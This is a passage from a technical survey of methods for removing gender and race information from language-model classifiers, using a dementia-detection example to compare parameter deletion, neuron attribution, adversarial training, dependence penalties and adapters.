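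The Dual Filter is now one of nineteen methods in the toolkit by Tan and colleagues, which allows tests on much larger datasets, including 25,880 hospital records with sex as the attribute and 447,998 online comments with race. They conclude that removing the correlation between attribute and label from the training data remains a strong baseline, which challenges every method here. A clinic can do this by leaving out examples until dementia is equally common among women and men. For DementiaBank, leaving out about 34 of the 126 women with dementia would be enough, which keeps 256 of the 290 people. A stronger imbalance would require leaving out more examples, and the clinic needs to know both the gender and the diagnosis of everyone in the training set. The Confounder Filter can use every example and take its gender labels from another source, so deleting weights has the most to offer on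 small datasets with a strong imbalance or incomplete records, although its benefits are also hardest to measure there.

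## Other ways to find the parameters to delete

The Confounder Filter and the Dual Filter rank weights by how much they change during training, but the dementia results suggest that a weight can change a lot without mattering much. Other methods train the mask that selects what to delete, use gradients to estimate how much each part of the network widens the gap between two groups, or compare the network's internal activity on texts that differ only in the sensitive attribute.

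The gradient and activity methods usually select neurons (here, the intermediate numbers in a feed-forward step) rather than single weights. BERT has 3,072 neurons in each of its twelve layers, or 36,864 in all. Setting a neuron to zero has the same effect as deleting the 768 weights in $W_2$ that multiply it.

### Learning the mask

Zhang, van de Meent and Wallace (2021), in *Disentangling Representations of Text by Masking Transformers*, left BERT's pretrained weights frozen and trained two masks, one for the task and one for the attribute. Each mask $M$ has a 1 for every weight it keeps and a 0 for every weight it deletes. A layer with weights $W$ and input $h$ then computes

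$$h'=h\cdot(W\circ M)$$

where ∘ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry. The masks apply only to the last six layers.

Training normally proceeds in small steps, and a mask entry can only jump between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues therefore store a continuous score $S_{ij}$ for each weight and compare it with a threshold $\tau$ whenever the model processes a text:

$$M_{ij}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if }S_{ij}\ge\tau\\ 0 & \text{if }S_{ij}<\tau\end{cases}$$

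This function is flat on both sides of the threshold, so ordinary training would never change the scores. The straight-through estimator gets around this by computing the gradient of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to the binary mask and applying it to the score, as if the threshold were not there:

$$S\leftarrow S-\eta\,\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial M}$$

Suppose the threshold is 0.5, a weight's score is 0.52, the gradient is 0.3 and the learning rate $\eta$ is 0.1. The positive gradient means that keeping the weight increases the loss. The score falls to 0.49, so the model runs without that weight until a later update raises the score above 0.5 again.

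The loss has three parts. One trains each masked network to predict its own label. Another compares texts in threes. In the dementia case, these could be a woman with dementia, a man with dementia and a healthy woman, with representations $z_0$, $z_1$ and $z_2$ under the task mask. The loss

$$\max\left(\lVert z_0-z_1\rVert-\lVert z_0-z_2\rVert+2,\;0\right)$$

is zero only when the two people with dementia are closer together than the two women, by a margin of at least 2. The attribute mask has the opposite requirement. The last part is a penalty on overlap. It is the number of weights that both masks keep, averaged over layers 7 to 12:

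$$\text{overlap}=\frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=7}^{12}\;\sum_{i,j}M^{\text{task}}_{k,ij}\,M^{\text{attribute}}_{k,ij}$$

Since this penalty drives the masks apart, finding little overlap afterwards would not show that BERT had stored the two kinds of information separately.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on detecting toxic tweets, with the author's race as the attribute. In their training set, 85% of the tweets by Black authors and 15% of those by white authors were labeled toxic. The test set was balanced. A fully fine-tuned BERT scored 70.4% on toxicity, and a probe recovered race from its representations 93.0% of the time, up from 76.8% before fine-tuning. The model with masked weights also scored 70.4% on toxicity, but the probe recovered race only 59.8% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. After adversarial training, the probe recovered race somewhat more often than this. Masking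 also reduced the differences between Black and white authors in true positive and true negative rates. The result is fairly directly relevant to the dementia problem because the model is a task classifier trained on deliberately skewed data.

Unlike the Confounder Filter, the method needs both the gender and the diagnosis of each speaker to form the groups of three, so a clinic cannot take its gender labels from a separate collection. Training also takes no less computation than fine-tuning, because six layers of BERT-base contain about 42 million weights in their main matrices and each weight needs two scores. Because the masks select from pretrained weights, the method replaces fine-tuning and does not correct an already fine-tuned model.

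### Attributing the gap to neurons

Integrated gradients are a general technique for dividing up responsibility for a network's output. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Devil is in the Neurons*, adapted it to the gap between two groups. They asked BERT to fill in the last word of sentences such as "The gender of this lonely person is …" and compared the probabilities of "female" and "male". For a neuron whose normal value on that sentence is $\bar w$, the score is

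$$\text{IG}^2(w)=\bar w\int_0^1\frac{\partial\,\big|P(d_1\mid t\bar w)-P(d_2\mid t\bar w)\big|}{\partial w}\,dt$$

where $P(d\mid t\bar w)$ is the probability of the group word $d$ when the neuron has a fraction $t$ of its normal value. Liu and colleagues approximate the integral in 20 steps.

Integrating a derivative gives back the total change, so the score is the gap with the neuron on minus the gap with the neuron off. Suppose BERT gives "female" 0.60 and "male" 0.30, and switching off a neuron changes these to 0.50 and 0.38. The gap falls from 0.30 to 0.12, so the neuron scores 0.18. If switching off another neuron widens the gap to 0.40, that neuron scores −0.10 and should stay. Liu and colleagues zero only neurons whose score is at least a fifth of the highest.

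Liu and colleagues scored neurons on 193,800 prompts, built from 17 sentence templates, 600 adjectives and 19 pairs of groups. The method found very few neurons per prompt, on average about one for gender and 15 for ethnicity in BERT. Zeroing them lowered BERT's stereotype score from 56.9 to 52.8 on StereoSet, a benchmark that pairs stereotyped sentences with anti-stereotyped ones and where 50 means no preference. BERT's language score, the share of cases where it ranks a meaningful sentence above a meaningless one, hardly changed, from 87.3 to 86.6. They also zeroed the same number of random neurons, a control missing from the dementia study, and this had very little effect on the gap.

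It matters that the score targets the gap between the two group words. When Liu and colleagues instead zeroed all the neurons they found to contribute to either word, the stereotype score came even closer to 50, at 51.0, but the language score fell sharply to 31.5.

Results on larger models are less consistent. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the 2024 method to the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1, and the stereotype score for gender stayed at 77.3. On the smaller Llama-3.2, it fell from 82.4 to 44.7, but the language score also fell, from 97.7 to 66.4. Lin, Li and colleagues suggest that neurons in the lower layers of a deep model have too little influence on the output. The method they propose considers only the values that enter the final layer, just before the model chooses a word.

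Lin and colleagues also replace the gap between two words with measures that can handle any number of groups. Their forward score integrates the gradient of $1/H$, where $H$ is the entropy of the model's predictions over the groups. For two groups, $1/H$ is about 1.4 when the prediction is 50–50 and about 3.1 when it is 90–10, so a neuron scores highly if it makes the model more certain about which group a person belongs to. The backward score puts the group into the prompt and measures how much the predicted stereotype words differ between groups. The forward version lowered Llama-3.1's gender score from 77.3 to 68.8 with no loss in the language score, but the model still preferred the stereotype in more than two thirds of cases.

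In *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (November 2026), Gamboa, Feng and Lee reported much larger reductions with a variant of the gap score. They dropped the absolute value and always subtracted the probability of the less stereotyped answer from that of the more stereotyped one, so a positive score means a neuron pushes towards the stereotype. They tested three instruction-tuned models on BBQ, a benchmark of questions about pairs of people. Many of the questions are ambiguous, and the right answer to those is "unknown".

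| Model | Bias before | Bias after | Accuracy on general knowledge before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.07 | 53.5% | 43.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.60 | 0.47 | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.39 | 0.29 | 41.0% | 39.5% |

The bias score is the number of stereotyped answers minus the number of anti-stereotyped answers, as a share of all answers. A model that guesses at random scores about zero. Llama's bias score fell the most, but its general knowledge score also dropped by ten points, so some of the fall in bias may come from damage to the model. Olmo's bias score fell less, but its result is easier to trust.

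Gradient attribution needs suitable prompts, but no further training or task labels. The gradients must be calculated again for every prompt, which is why Gamboa and colleagues left out models above 8 billion parameters. Nearly all the evidence comes from general language models, where "bias" means preferring a stereotyped word or answer. A dementia classifier can have no such preference and still flag too many healthy women. In *Tracing Stereotypes in Pre-trained Transformers* (2026), the work closest to fine-tuned classifiers, Voria, Openja and colleagues used 10,180 prompts to find neurons in BERT models that help complete stereotyped sentences. They then suppressed these neurons and measured performance on tasks such as detecting incivility and classifying software requirements. Performance fell only slightly, but they did not check whether errors on these tasks became more equal between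 groups.

### Comparing activations

A cheaper approach is to run the model on two prompts that differ in one attribute and see which neurons respond differently. Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026), in *Fairness Pruning*, used pairs such as "A man approached the officer on the street. The officer assumed" and the same text with "woman". The score of neuron $i$ in layer $l$ is

$$\text{BiasScore}_{i,l}=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\left|\mu\big(a^{(1)}_{i,l,p}\big)-\mu\big(a^{(2)}_{i,l,p}\big)\right|$$

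where $P$ is the set of prompt pairs, $a^{(1)}$ and $a^{(2)}$ are the neuron's values on the two prompts, and $\mu$ averages over the tokens. Both prompts must have the same number of tokens. The English set has only 70 pairs across five attributes, and because the method needs no gradients, it runs in minutes on a consumer graphics card.

Martra and colleagues zeroed between 1 and 40 of the 131,072 neurons in Llama-3.2-1B. With 5 or 20 neurons zeroed, the model kept an average of 99.49% of its original performance across five general-capability benchmarks. They did not run these benchmarks with 40 zeroed. They conclude that demographic information and general capability use separable circuits, but they did not zero a random set of neurons for comparison, and zeroing 20 at random would probably also do little harm.

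The effect on bias was erratic. These are the BBQ scores for religion, in percent, after zeroing the neurons with the highest scores for religion:

| Model | Neurons zeroed | Bias on ambiguous questions | Bias on questions with a clear answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0 | 5.33 | 3.74 |
| | 1 | 5.00 | 4.76 |
| | 5 | 3.67 | 4.63 |
| | 40 | 6.67 | 6.62 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0 | 6.00 | 3.84 |
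| | 5 | 6.67 | 4.00 |
| | 20 | 1.50 | −1.67 |

A negative score means that the model favours anti-stereotyped answers. The models' generated text also changed in both directions, becoming less hostile in one example and more hostile in another. In the smaller model's original text, a police officer threatened to shoot a Black man. After Martra and colleagues zeroed five neurons for race, the officer only wanted to search him. The same change made neighbours who had been confused about a Latino family's origins hate the family instead.

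Some of this variation may be noise. BBQ has 600 ambiguous questions about religion, so the fall from 5.33% to 3.67% means the surplus of stereotyped answers fell from 32 to 22. A net change of ten answers is weak evidence. The larger model's change from 36 to 9 is more convincing.

### Why deleting more neurons can bring the bias back

Martra and colleagues attribute the erratic results to the absolute value in their score. It records how strongly a neuron responds to a change of attribute, but not whether the response strengthens or weakens the stereotype. Suppose four neurons push a model's answers towards a stereotype by +5, −4, +3 and −1, and that the sizes of their activation differences have the same order. The total push is +3. Deleting neurons from the top of the unsigned ranking has this effect:

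| Neurons deleted | Remaining push |
|---|---|
| None | +3 |
| +5 | −2 |
| +5, −4 | +2 |
| +5, −4, +3 | −1 |

The bias reverses with every deletion. With signed scores, one could delete only the +3 neuron and be left with no push at all.

Martra and colleagues propose a signed score, calculated from prompt pairs where we know beforehand which prompt leads to the biased response. This would help, but the sign of a neuron's activation difference can differ from the sign of its effect on the output. A neuron that is more active when the prompt mentions a Muslim could make a hostile continuation either more or less likely, depending on the weights later applied to its value. The gap gradient of Liu and colleagues includes those later weights, which is a strong reason to prefer it despite the extra computation.

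Two results support this preference. Gamboa and colleagues also tried an activation score, which looks for neurons that are active mostly on one kind of biased text. Zeroing those neurons reduced bias by 1% to 20% in the three models, compared with 22% to 85% for the gradient score. The setup put the activation score at somewhat of a disadvantage, because the unbiased texts came from Wikipedia and also differed from the biased ones in style. D'Souza (2026), in *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, looked for neurons in GPT-2 that respond more to stereotyped words than to others, and for neurons that help a probe recognise stereotyped sentences. Zeroing the most influential ones hardly changed how likely the model was to produce stereotypes.

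Different scores can pick out neurons at opposite ends of the network. Martra and colleagues found the strongest response to demographic attributes in the final layer of all three models they studied, and Liu and colleagues found over half of BERT's bias neurons in its final layer. But *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) found most gender neurons in the first three layers of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Its score keeps the sign and sorts neurons into feminine, masculine and neutral. The study looked for neurons that control gendered wording, such as pronouns and job titles, which a model can represent in its early layers without having formed any stereotype.

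### Attention heads and pruning for compression

One way to get the sign right is to delete a component and measure what happens. An earlier method that Dasu, Rashid and colleagues (2025) describe in *Attention Pruning* does this for each attention head $h$ in a model $\Theta$:

$$z_{\text{bias}}(h)=\text{bias}(\Theta)-\text{bias}(\Theta\text{ without }h)$$

A positive value means that removing the head reduces bias. The effects of removing individual heads do not add up, so removing two heads that each seem to increase bias may not help at all. Dasu and colleagues therefore search over combinations of heads. Testing one combination on a large model takes minutes, so they train small networks to predict the outcome and use those predictions in the search. Their method reduced gender bias, measured as differences in the toxicity of text generated about different groups, by up to 40%.

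Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025), in *Less Is More?*, combine activations and gradients to choose individual weights to delete. They choose weights with low input activity but a large gradient, which do little to process the input but strongly affect the output. Models pruned this way wrote summaries that represented opposing opinions more evenly than those from models pruned by most other methods. Across all the methods, though, deleting more weights generally made the summaries less fair.

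Ordinary pruning, which deletes weights to make a model smaller, can also increase bias with little loss of overall performance. Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, tested Wanda, a popular method that deletes weights with the smallest product of weight size and input activity. Deleting half the weights of Mistral-7B raised its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by only 3.5%, but the share of ambiguous BBQ questions it answered with a stereotype rose from 28% to 52%. Two other models showed almost no change in bias when Wanda deleted 50% of their weights, but a large increase at 70%. Rath and Maliakkal attribute the increase to a weaker tendency to abstain, because the pruned models chose "unknown" less often. A dementia classifier has no "unknown" option, but a good overall score after deletion is still poor evidence that its treatment of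 groups is unchanged.

### Does ranking by weight change have the same flaw?

The Confounder Filter also averages absolute values, so it discards the sign of each weight's change. Suppose one weight in a dementia classifier raises the predicted probability of dementia for women's wording, and another lowers it by nearly as much. Both may change a lot when the model learns to predict gender. If the filter deletes only the weight that lowers the probability, the classifier becomes more biased against healthy women. Recording the direction of each change would not solve this, because the direction shows how the weight helps to predict gender, not how it affects the dementia prediction.

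The sign problem probably matters less when as many weights are deleted as in Sheng and colleagues' work. Deleting 10% of BERT removes 11 million weights, rather than 40 neurons. If a deletion removes nearly everything that carries information about gender, the direction of each weight's effect no longer matters. This would fit the dementia results, in which the gap generally narrowed instead of swinging back and forth. But such a large deletion also removes much else, and if a clinic deletes only a few weights to limit the damage, the sign problem returns.

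Learned masks avoid the problem, because the gradient that updates a score shows whether keeping the weight raises or lowers the loss, given everything else the mask has already deleted. A similar score would be possible for a classifier that is already fine-tuned. Let $G$ be the average predicted probability of dementia for healthy women minus the average for healthy men. If $G$ is positive, deleting a weight $w_i$ changes it by roughly

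$$\Delta G\approx-w_i\,\frac{\partial G}{\partial w_i}$$

Deleting a weight of 0.5 would narrow the gap by about 0.1 if the derivative is 0.2, or widen it by the same amount if the derivative is −0.2. The calculation requires only data from healthy speakers of known gender, which Sheng and colleagues already use to train their gender model. One pass through the data gives a score for every weight in the network. The estimate is reliable only for small changes, so a clinic would have to delete a few weights at a time and recalculate.

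## Adversarial training: making the attribute unpredictable during fine-tuning

Deletion can only remove part of what a fine-tuned model already computes. Adversarial training optimizes the encoder to perform the task and hide the attribute at the same time, so supporters argue that the encoder can learn new features that are useful for the task but don't reveal the attribute.

Suppose a dementia classifier computes two numbers, A and B. A rises with both dementia and wording typical of women, while B rises only with that wording. Deleting A removes the signs of dementia, and deleting B leaves the gender information in A. Adversarial training can teach the encoder to compute A − B, which cancels the gender information and keeps the signs of dementia. A mask that deletes parameters cannot create this subtraction if the fine-tuned model does not already contain it.

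### The objective and the reversed gradient

The usual design has an encoder $h$, a task head $c$ that predicts the label $y$, and an adversary $a$, a small network that predicts the attribute $z$ from the representation $h(x)$. With $L$ for the prediction error, the two training goals are

$$\min_{a}\;L\big(a(h(x)),z\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\min_{h,c}\;L\big(c(h(x)),y\big)-\lambda\,L\big(a(h(x)),z\big)$$

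Training updates the adversary's weights to lower its error in predicting gender, and updates the encoder's weights to raise that error while lowering the error in predicting dementia. The coefficient λ controls how much the gender error counts relative to the dementia error in the encoder's updates, and λ = 0 gives ordinary fine-tuning.

Yaroslav Ganin and Victor Lempitsky found a way to pursue both goals in one pass, which they described in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014). Their aim was to make a classifier trained on one source of data work on another. They placed a gradient reversal layer between the representation and the adversary. It passes the representation through unchanged, but when training sends the gradient back, the layer multiplies it by −λ. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) defines the layer, for λ = 1, by two equations that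 no ordinary function could satisfy together:

$$\mathcal{R}(\mathbf{x})=\mathbf{x},\qquad\frac{d\mathcal{R}}{d\mathbf{x}}=-\mathbf{I}$$

A model with a single shared weight shows the effect. Let the weight be 0.5 and the input feature 1, so the representation is 0.5. The task head multiplies the representation by 2, the adversary multiplies it by 4, and each turns the result into a probability with the logistic function. The speaker is a woman with dementia.

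1. The task head's score is 1.0, a dementia probability of 0.73. The adversary's score is 2.0, a probability of 0.88 that the speaker is a woman.
2. For the usual cross-entropy error, the gradient at each score is the predicted probability minus the true value, which gives −0.27 for dementia and −0.12 for gender.
3. Multiplying by the head weights gives gradients on the shared weight of −0.54 and −0.48. Training moves a weight against its gradient, so both predictions would improve if the shared weight rose.
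4. The reversal layer turns −0.48 into +0.48λ, and the shared weight receives −0.54 + 0.48λ.

| λ | Gradient on the shared weight | Shared weight after a step with learning rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.54 | 0.554 |
| 1 | −0.06 | 0.506 |
| 2 | +0.42 | 0.458 |

The adversary's own weight gets the ordinary gradient and rises slightly, so the adversary keeps learning to predict gender while the encoder changes.

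If the same wording came from a healthy woman, the task gradient would be +1.46, and both parts would push the shared weight down. The two parts push in opposite directions for women with dementia and for healthy men. With α = 3 and equal numbers of women and men, those two groups make up 75% of the training set, so stronger confounding means the adversary opposes the task on more of the training examples.

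### What a fresh probe recovers

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, showed that an adversary's failure is poor evidence that the attribute is gone. They trained LSTMs, a pre-transformer type of recurrent network, to predict a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. They balanced the data so that the label gave no information about the author's race, gender or age. In the sentiment model, the adversary's accuracy on race soon fell to around chance (50%), and it was 49.0% after 50 passes through the data. They then froze the encoder and trained a new probe with the same architecture on the same data, which predicted race with 56.0% accuracy.

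| Task and attribute | Probe accuracy without an adversary | With an adversary | Task accuracy without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4% | 64.7% |
| Mentions, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2% | 81.5% |
| Mentions, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5% | 75.6% |
| Mentions, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7% | 72.5% |

For gender and age, adversarial training reduced leakage by only about two points and lowered task accuracy by about the same amount. On tweets not used in the adversarial training, the probe predicted race even more accurately, at 59.7%.

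Elazar and Goldberg looked for the source of the remaining leakage. Probes could recover race even from the tweets used to train the encoder, so overfitting did not explain it. The tweets that probes repeatedly classified correctly contained rarer words, which may have leaked race because training updated their embeddings too seldom. But when they combined parts of a leaky encoder with parts of a better-protected one, the recurrent layer contributed more leakage than the embeddings.

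In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (2019), Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, including Elazar, questioned what such a probe measures. They repeated the gender and age experiments, then tested the trained probes on other collections of text. On the original collection, with no author in both training and test data, the probes for the adversarially trained encoders scored 53.7% for gender and 53.5% for age. On most of the new collections, they scored close to 50%. The probes for the ordinary encoder did no better there, although they had reached 67.9% for age on the original collection. Barrett and colleagues concluded that the probes had learned correlations specific to one sample, which would not bias decisions about new people.

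Their result does not cover race, which Elazar and Goldberg inferred partly from dialect and which leaked most. One exception to the result was the age probe for the adversarially trained encoder, which scored 55.1% on blogs. Barrett and colleagues also applied existing probes to new collections without training new ones there, so the representations may have contained information about gender in a form those probes did not use. They say their findings do not settle whether adversarial training is a good method. The practical lesson for a clinic is to test a probe on speakers from a different source as well as on held-out speakers from its own.

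### How information survives a defeated adversary

The adversary always lags slightly behind the encoder, which changes after every step. Suppose the encoder represents women as +1 and men as −1, and the adversary learns that positive means "woman". If the encoder swaps the signs, the adversary is wrong every time, although the representation reveals gender as clearly as before. The adversary then learns the new rule, and the encoder can swap the signs again. Averaged over time, the adversary's accuracy could be near 50% even though the representation has lost no information about gender. A probe trained on the frozen encoder can learn the rule because the signs no longer change.

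An adversary can also be too simple to detect the attribute. If half the women are at −1, half are at +1 and all the men are at 0, no single cut-off separates the groups well, but a network that can detect distance from zero separates them perfectly. This cannot be the whole explanation for Elazar and Goldberg's result, because their probe had the same architecture as their adversary. Nor does it explain a result in *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026), which examines the vectors a language model produces while summarising health records. Training against a two-layer adversary reduced the accuracy of a simpler probe, a logistic regression, from 76.9% to 70.0% on recorded gender, where chance is 50%.

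*Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) also recovered attributes with a logistic regression after adversarial training. It gives limited adversary capacity and correlation between the attribute and the prediction target as causes. In the dementia case at α = 3, the correlation alone would let a probe guess gender correctly 75% of the time from a model that detected dementia perfectly and used nothing else. An adversary trained on the same skewed data would therefore penalise the encoder for representing dementia.

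### Stronger adversaries and separate data

Elazar and Goldberg found that larger adversaries, larger values of λ and several adversaries at once each helped in some settings. Increasing the adversary's hidden units from 300 to 8,000 reduced the probe's accuracy on gender from 58.5% to 55.4%, but no larger adversary improved on the original for race in the sentiment task. Five adversaries with different random starting weights reduced leakage in all three settings they tested, to 54.8% for race, 54.1% for gender and 55.7% for age. Leakage of race was higher with two adversaries than with one.

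When Elazar and Goldberg skewed the sentiment data so that race and sentiment were correlated, larger adversaries made leakage worse. The probe's accuracy was 60.6% with a single standard adversary and between 63.8% and 69.4% with larger ones. Using five adversaries lowered it to 58.6%, but task accuracy fell from 76.8% to 71.5%. They also tried restarting the adversary at intervals and training it for a while before its gradient reached the encoder. Neither helped, which suggests that an out-of-date adversary is only part of the problem.

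Several adversaries may all learn the same cue. To prevent this, Xudong Han, Timothy Baldwin and Trevor Cohn add a difference loss in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training* (2021), a penalty that pushes the hidden vectors of each pair of adversaries towards orthogonality. One adversary might then rely on pronouns and another on topics, so the encoder has to hide both. *EMO-Debias* (2025) benchmarks a version with three such adversaries among other methods for removing gender information from models that recognise emotion in speech. Hauzenberger and colleagues used five two-layer adversaries with BERT and averaged their losses.

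The adversary and the task head can also train on different examples. *Decoupling Adversarial Training for Fair NLP* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2021) kept a pretrained tweet encoder fixed and trained three layers on top of it to classify sentiment. Race labels for only 10% of the 100,000 training tweets gave about the same trade-off between accuracy and the gap in true positive rates as labels for all of them. With 1%, the gap still narrowed, but accuracy fell more. In a test on hate speech with age as the attribute, 0.1% of the labels, or about 31 tweets, worked nearly as well as the full set. So few tweets can hardly teach an adversary how age shows in writing, so some of the benefit may come from disturbing training rather than from removing age information.

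Race labels from a separate hate speech collection also helped the sentiment model, though less than labels for 1% of its own data. The Confounder Filter's ability to take gender labels from another source is one of the main arguments for it, and this result weakens that argument. Training the adversary on separate data could also reduce the conflict between removing gender and detecting dementia. A clinic could train it only on healthy speakers, as Sheng and colleagues did with their gender model, so that signs of dementia would no longer help it predict gender. Han and colleagues did not test this.

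### Replacing the adversary with a measure of dependence

Mutual information measures how much a representation $R$ reveals about an attribute $Z$:

$$I(Z;R)=H(Z)-H(Z\mid R)$$

Here $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the attribute before seeing the representation, and $H(Z\mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. An adversary's average cross-entropy is never below $H(Z\mid R)$, so subtracting the cross-entropy from $H(Z)$ gives a lower bound on the mutual information. With equal numbers of women and men, $H(Z)$ is 1 bit. An adversary that gives every speaker a 0.5 probability of being a woman has a cross-entropy of 1 bit, so the lower bound is zero, which is uninformative because mutual information is never negative.

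To guarantee a reduction in mutual information, training needs to minimise an upper bound on it. *Improving Disentangled Text Representation Learning with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Pengyu Cheng and colleagues, 2020) proposes one, noting that most earlier estimates were lower bounds and therefore unsuitable for minimisation. *A Novel Estimator of Mutual Information for Learning to Disentangle Textual Representations* (Colombo, Clavel and Piantanida, 2021) derives another, which controls the approximation error using the Rényi divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The paper reports more precise control over how much of the attribute to remove than earlier methods allowed.

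Maximum mean discrepancy compares the two groups' representations directly. For groups $A$ and $B$, the loss that Hauzenberger and colleagues use is

$$\left(\frac{1}{|X^A|}\sum_{x\in X^A}\phi(h(x))-\frac{1}{|X^B|}\sum_{x\in X^B}\phi(h(x))\right)^2$$

The function $\phi$ transforms each representation before averaging. In the earlier example, with women at −1 and +1 and men at 0, both groups average zero. If $\phi$ squares each value, the averages become 1 for women and 0 for men, and the loss reflects the difference. Hauzenberger and colleagues use a combination of Gaussian kernels, which can detect many kinds of difference at once. This method has no adversary that could fail to keep up with the main model, but each estimate depends on the few texts in one training batch. In their experiments, this loss usually left more leakage than an adversary did.

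### Instability and the cost of choosing λ

Adversarial training can fail. With λ = 5, Elazar and Goldberg's sentiment classifier never rose above 50% accuracy, and with ten adversaries they could not train the model on the main task at all. Brian Hu Zhang, Blake Lemoine and Margaret Mitchell, who helped to establish the method for fairness, call it "hard to get right and often touchy" in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (2018), because poor settings quickly make training diverge. A common precaution is to start with a small λ. Kim, Yoon and colleagues raised it from 0.0096 to 1.0 over the first 200 training steps in *Domain Adversarial Training for Mitigating Gender Bias in Speech-based Mental Health Detection* (2025).

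Each final value of λ also requires a new training run, which the Dual Filter avoids.

### Tests on fine-tuned models in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies often report that adversarial training improves the task, which is weak evidence that it removed the attribute. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned three speech transformers to detect depression, with gender as the attribute. Average F1, which combines precision and recall, rose by as much as 13.29 points. They describe the difference between men and women as much smaller afterwards, but their figures for depression show little change:

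| Model | Difference in average F1 between men and women, ordinary fine-tuning | With an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |
| HuBERT | 12.9 | 11.1 |
| WavLM | 16.6 | 17.0 |

For post-traumatic stress disorder, the difference for WavLM did narrow substantially, from 30.6 to 12.0 points.

The test data could not have shown a benefit from ignoring gender in depression detection. In the training set, 30% of the women's speech segments and 18% of the men's came from depressed speakers. In the test set, the shares were 74% and 19%, so a model that associated women with depression had an advantage. HuBERT's gain, the largest, is also hard to reconcile with its results by gender. Its F1 for the depressed class was 58.2 overall, but 33.7 for men and 48.6 for women. An overall F1 is a weighted average of the two groups' scores and must lie between them, so these figures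 cannot all come from the same predictions.

Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, show more clearly how much information an adversary leaves behind. They used a related set of interviews and treated the speaker's identity as the attribute. When the same people appeared in training and test data, a fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 model detected depression with 97.7% accuracy and identified which of 38 people was speaking with 91.0% accuracy. An adversary reduced speaker identification to 67.3%, still far above the 2.6% expected by chance. For people absent from training, depression accuracy rose from 58.7% to 62.4% with the adversary, but fell from 70.3% to 66.6% in a second version of the model. For dementia, *Multi-Level Privacy-Preserving Dementia Detection from Speech via Targeted Adversarial Obfuscation* (2026) adds noise to the parts of the representation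 that best identify the speaker, because adversarial training alone may leave identifying information behind.

Results for text classifiers are also mixed. Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026), in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, fine-tuned RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, to detect hate speech, treating the group a post targets as the sensitive attribute. Adding an adversary raised accuracy from 74.8% to 75.9%. It also made the model's explanations match human annotations more evenly across groups, but that is little evidence of whether its errors became more equal. *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models* (2025) examined individual predictions and found that adversarial training made some models flag tweets in African American English that the ordinary model had correctly classified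 as harmless.

Removing gendered words from the text is simpler than adversarial training and sometimes works better. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, scored synthetic job applications using frozen text encoders with trainable layers on top. For each model, they compared the share of the best-qualified men placed in its top 100 with the share of the best-qualified women. With RoBERTa, an adversary reduced the difference between those shares from 0.545 to 0.212, but removing names, pronouns and titles from the biographies reduced it to 0.129 without an adversary. Combining the two methods narrowed the difference further for five of the nine encoders and widened it for the other four. Such editing is less useful for a dementia classifier, because pronoun use may itself be a sign of the disease.

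Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *fairBERTs*, use an adversary to train a correction that they add to BERT's representation just before classification. On a toxicity task with the gender mentioned in a comment as the attribute, this reduced the parity gap from 0.067 to 0.023, while accuracy fell only from 93.3% to 92.9%. In plots of the representations, the genders were separate before the correction and mixed afterwards, though the researchers did not train a probe to check. When they added corrections trained this way to an ordinary BERT classifier without retraining it, its parity gap fell to 0.032 and its accuracy to 90.7%.

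## Adapters and sparse add-on modules: keeping the model and attaching the correction

Adversarial training permanently changes the whole model, so a developer who may later want the attribute information for some inputs has to keep a second copy. Modular methods store the correction in a separate part, which users can switch on or off.

Kumar, Lesota and colleagues (2023) use two search queries in *Parameter-efficient Modularised Bias Mitigation via AdapterFusion* to argue for debiasing that can be switched on or off. A search engine should ignore gender when someone asks how to become a CEO, but it may need gender information to answer a question about early symptoms of pregnancy. Users may also accept a loss of accuracy for one purpose but not for another. A clinic might want its dementia classifier to ignore gender but still use age, because dementia is more common in older people.

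Storing a separate model for each combination of removed attributes quickly becomes impractical as the number of attributes grows. Three attributes give eight combinations, which would take eight fine-tuned models of 110 million parameters each. With modules, a developer could in principle store one model and three small corrections.

### How an adapter works

An adapter is a small network inserted into the layers of a frozen transformer. Xie and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Parameter-Efficient Methods for Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models*, place one after the feed-forward step of every BERT layer, where it changes each token's vector $h$:

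$$h\leftarrow h+f(hW_{\text{down}})\,W_{\text{up}}$$

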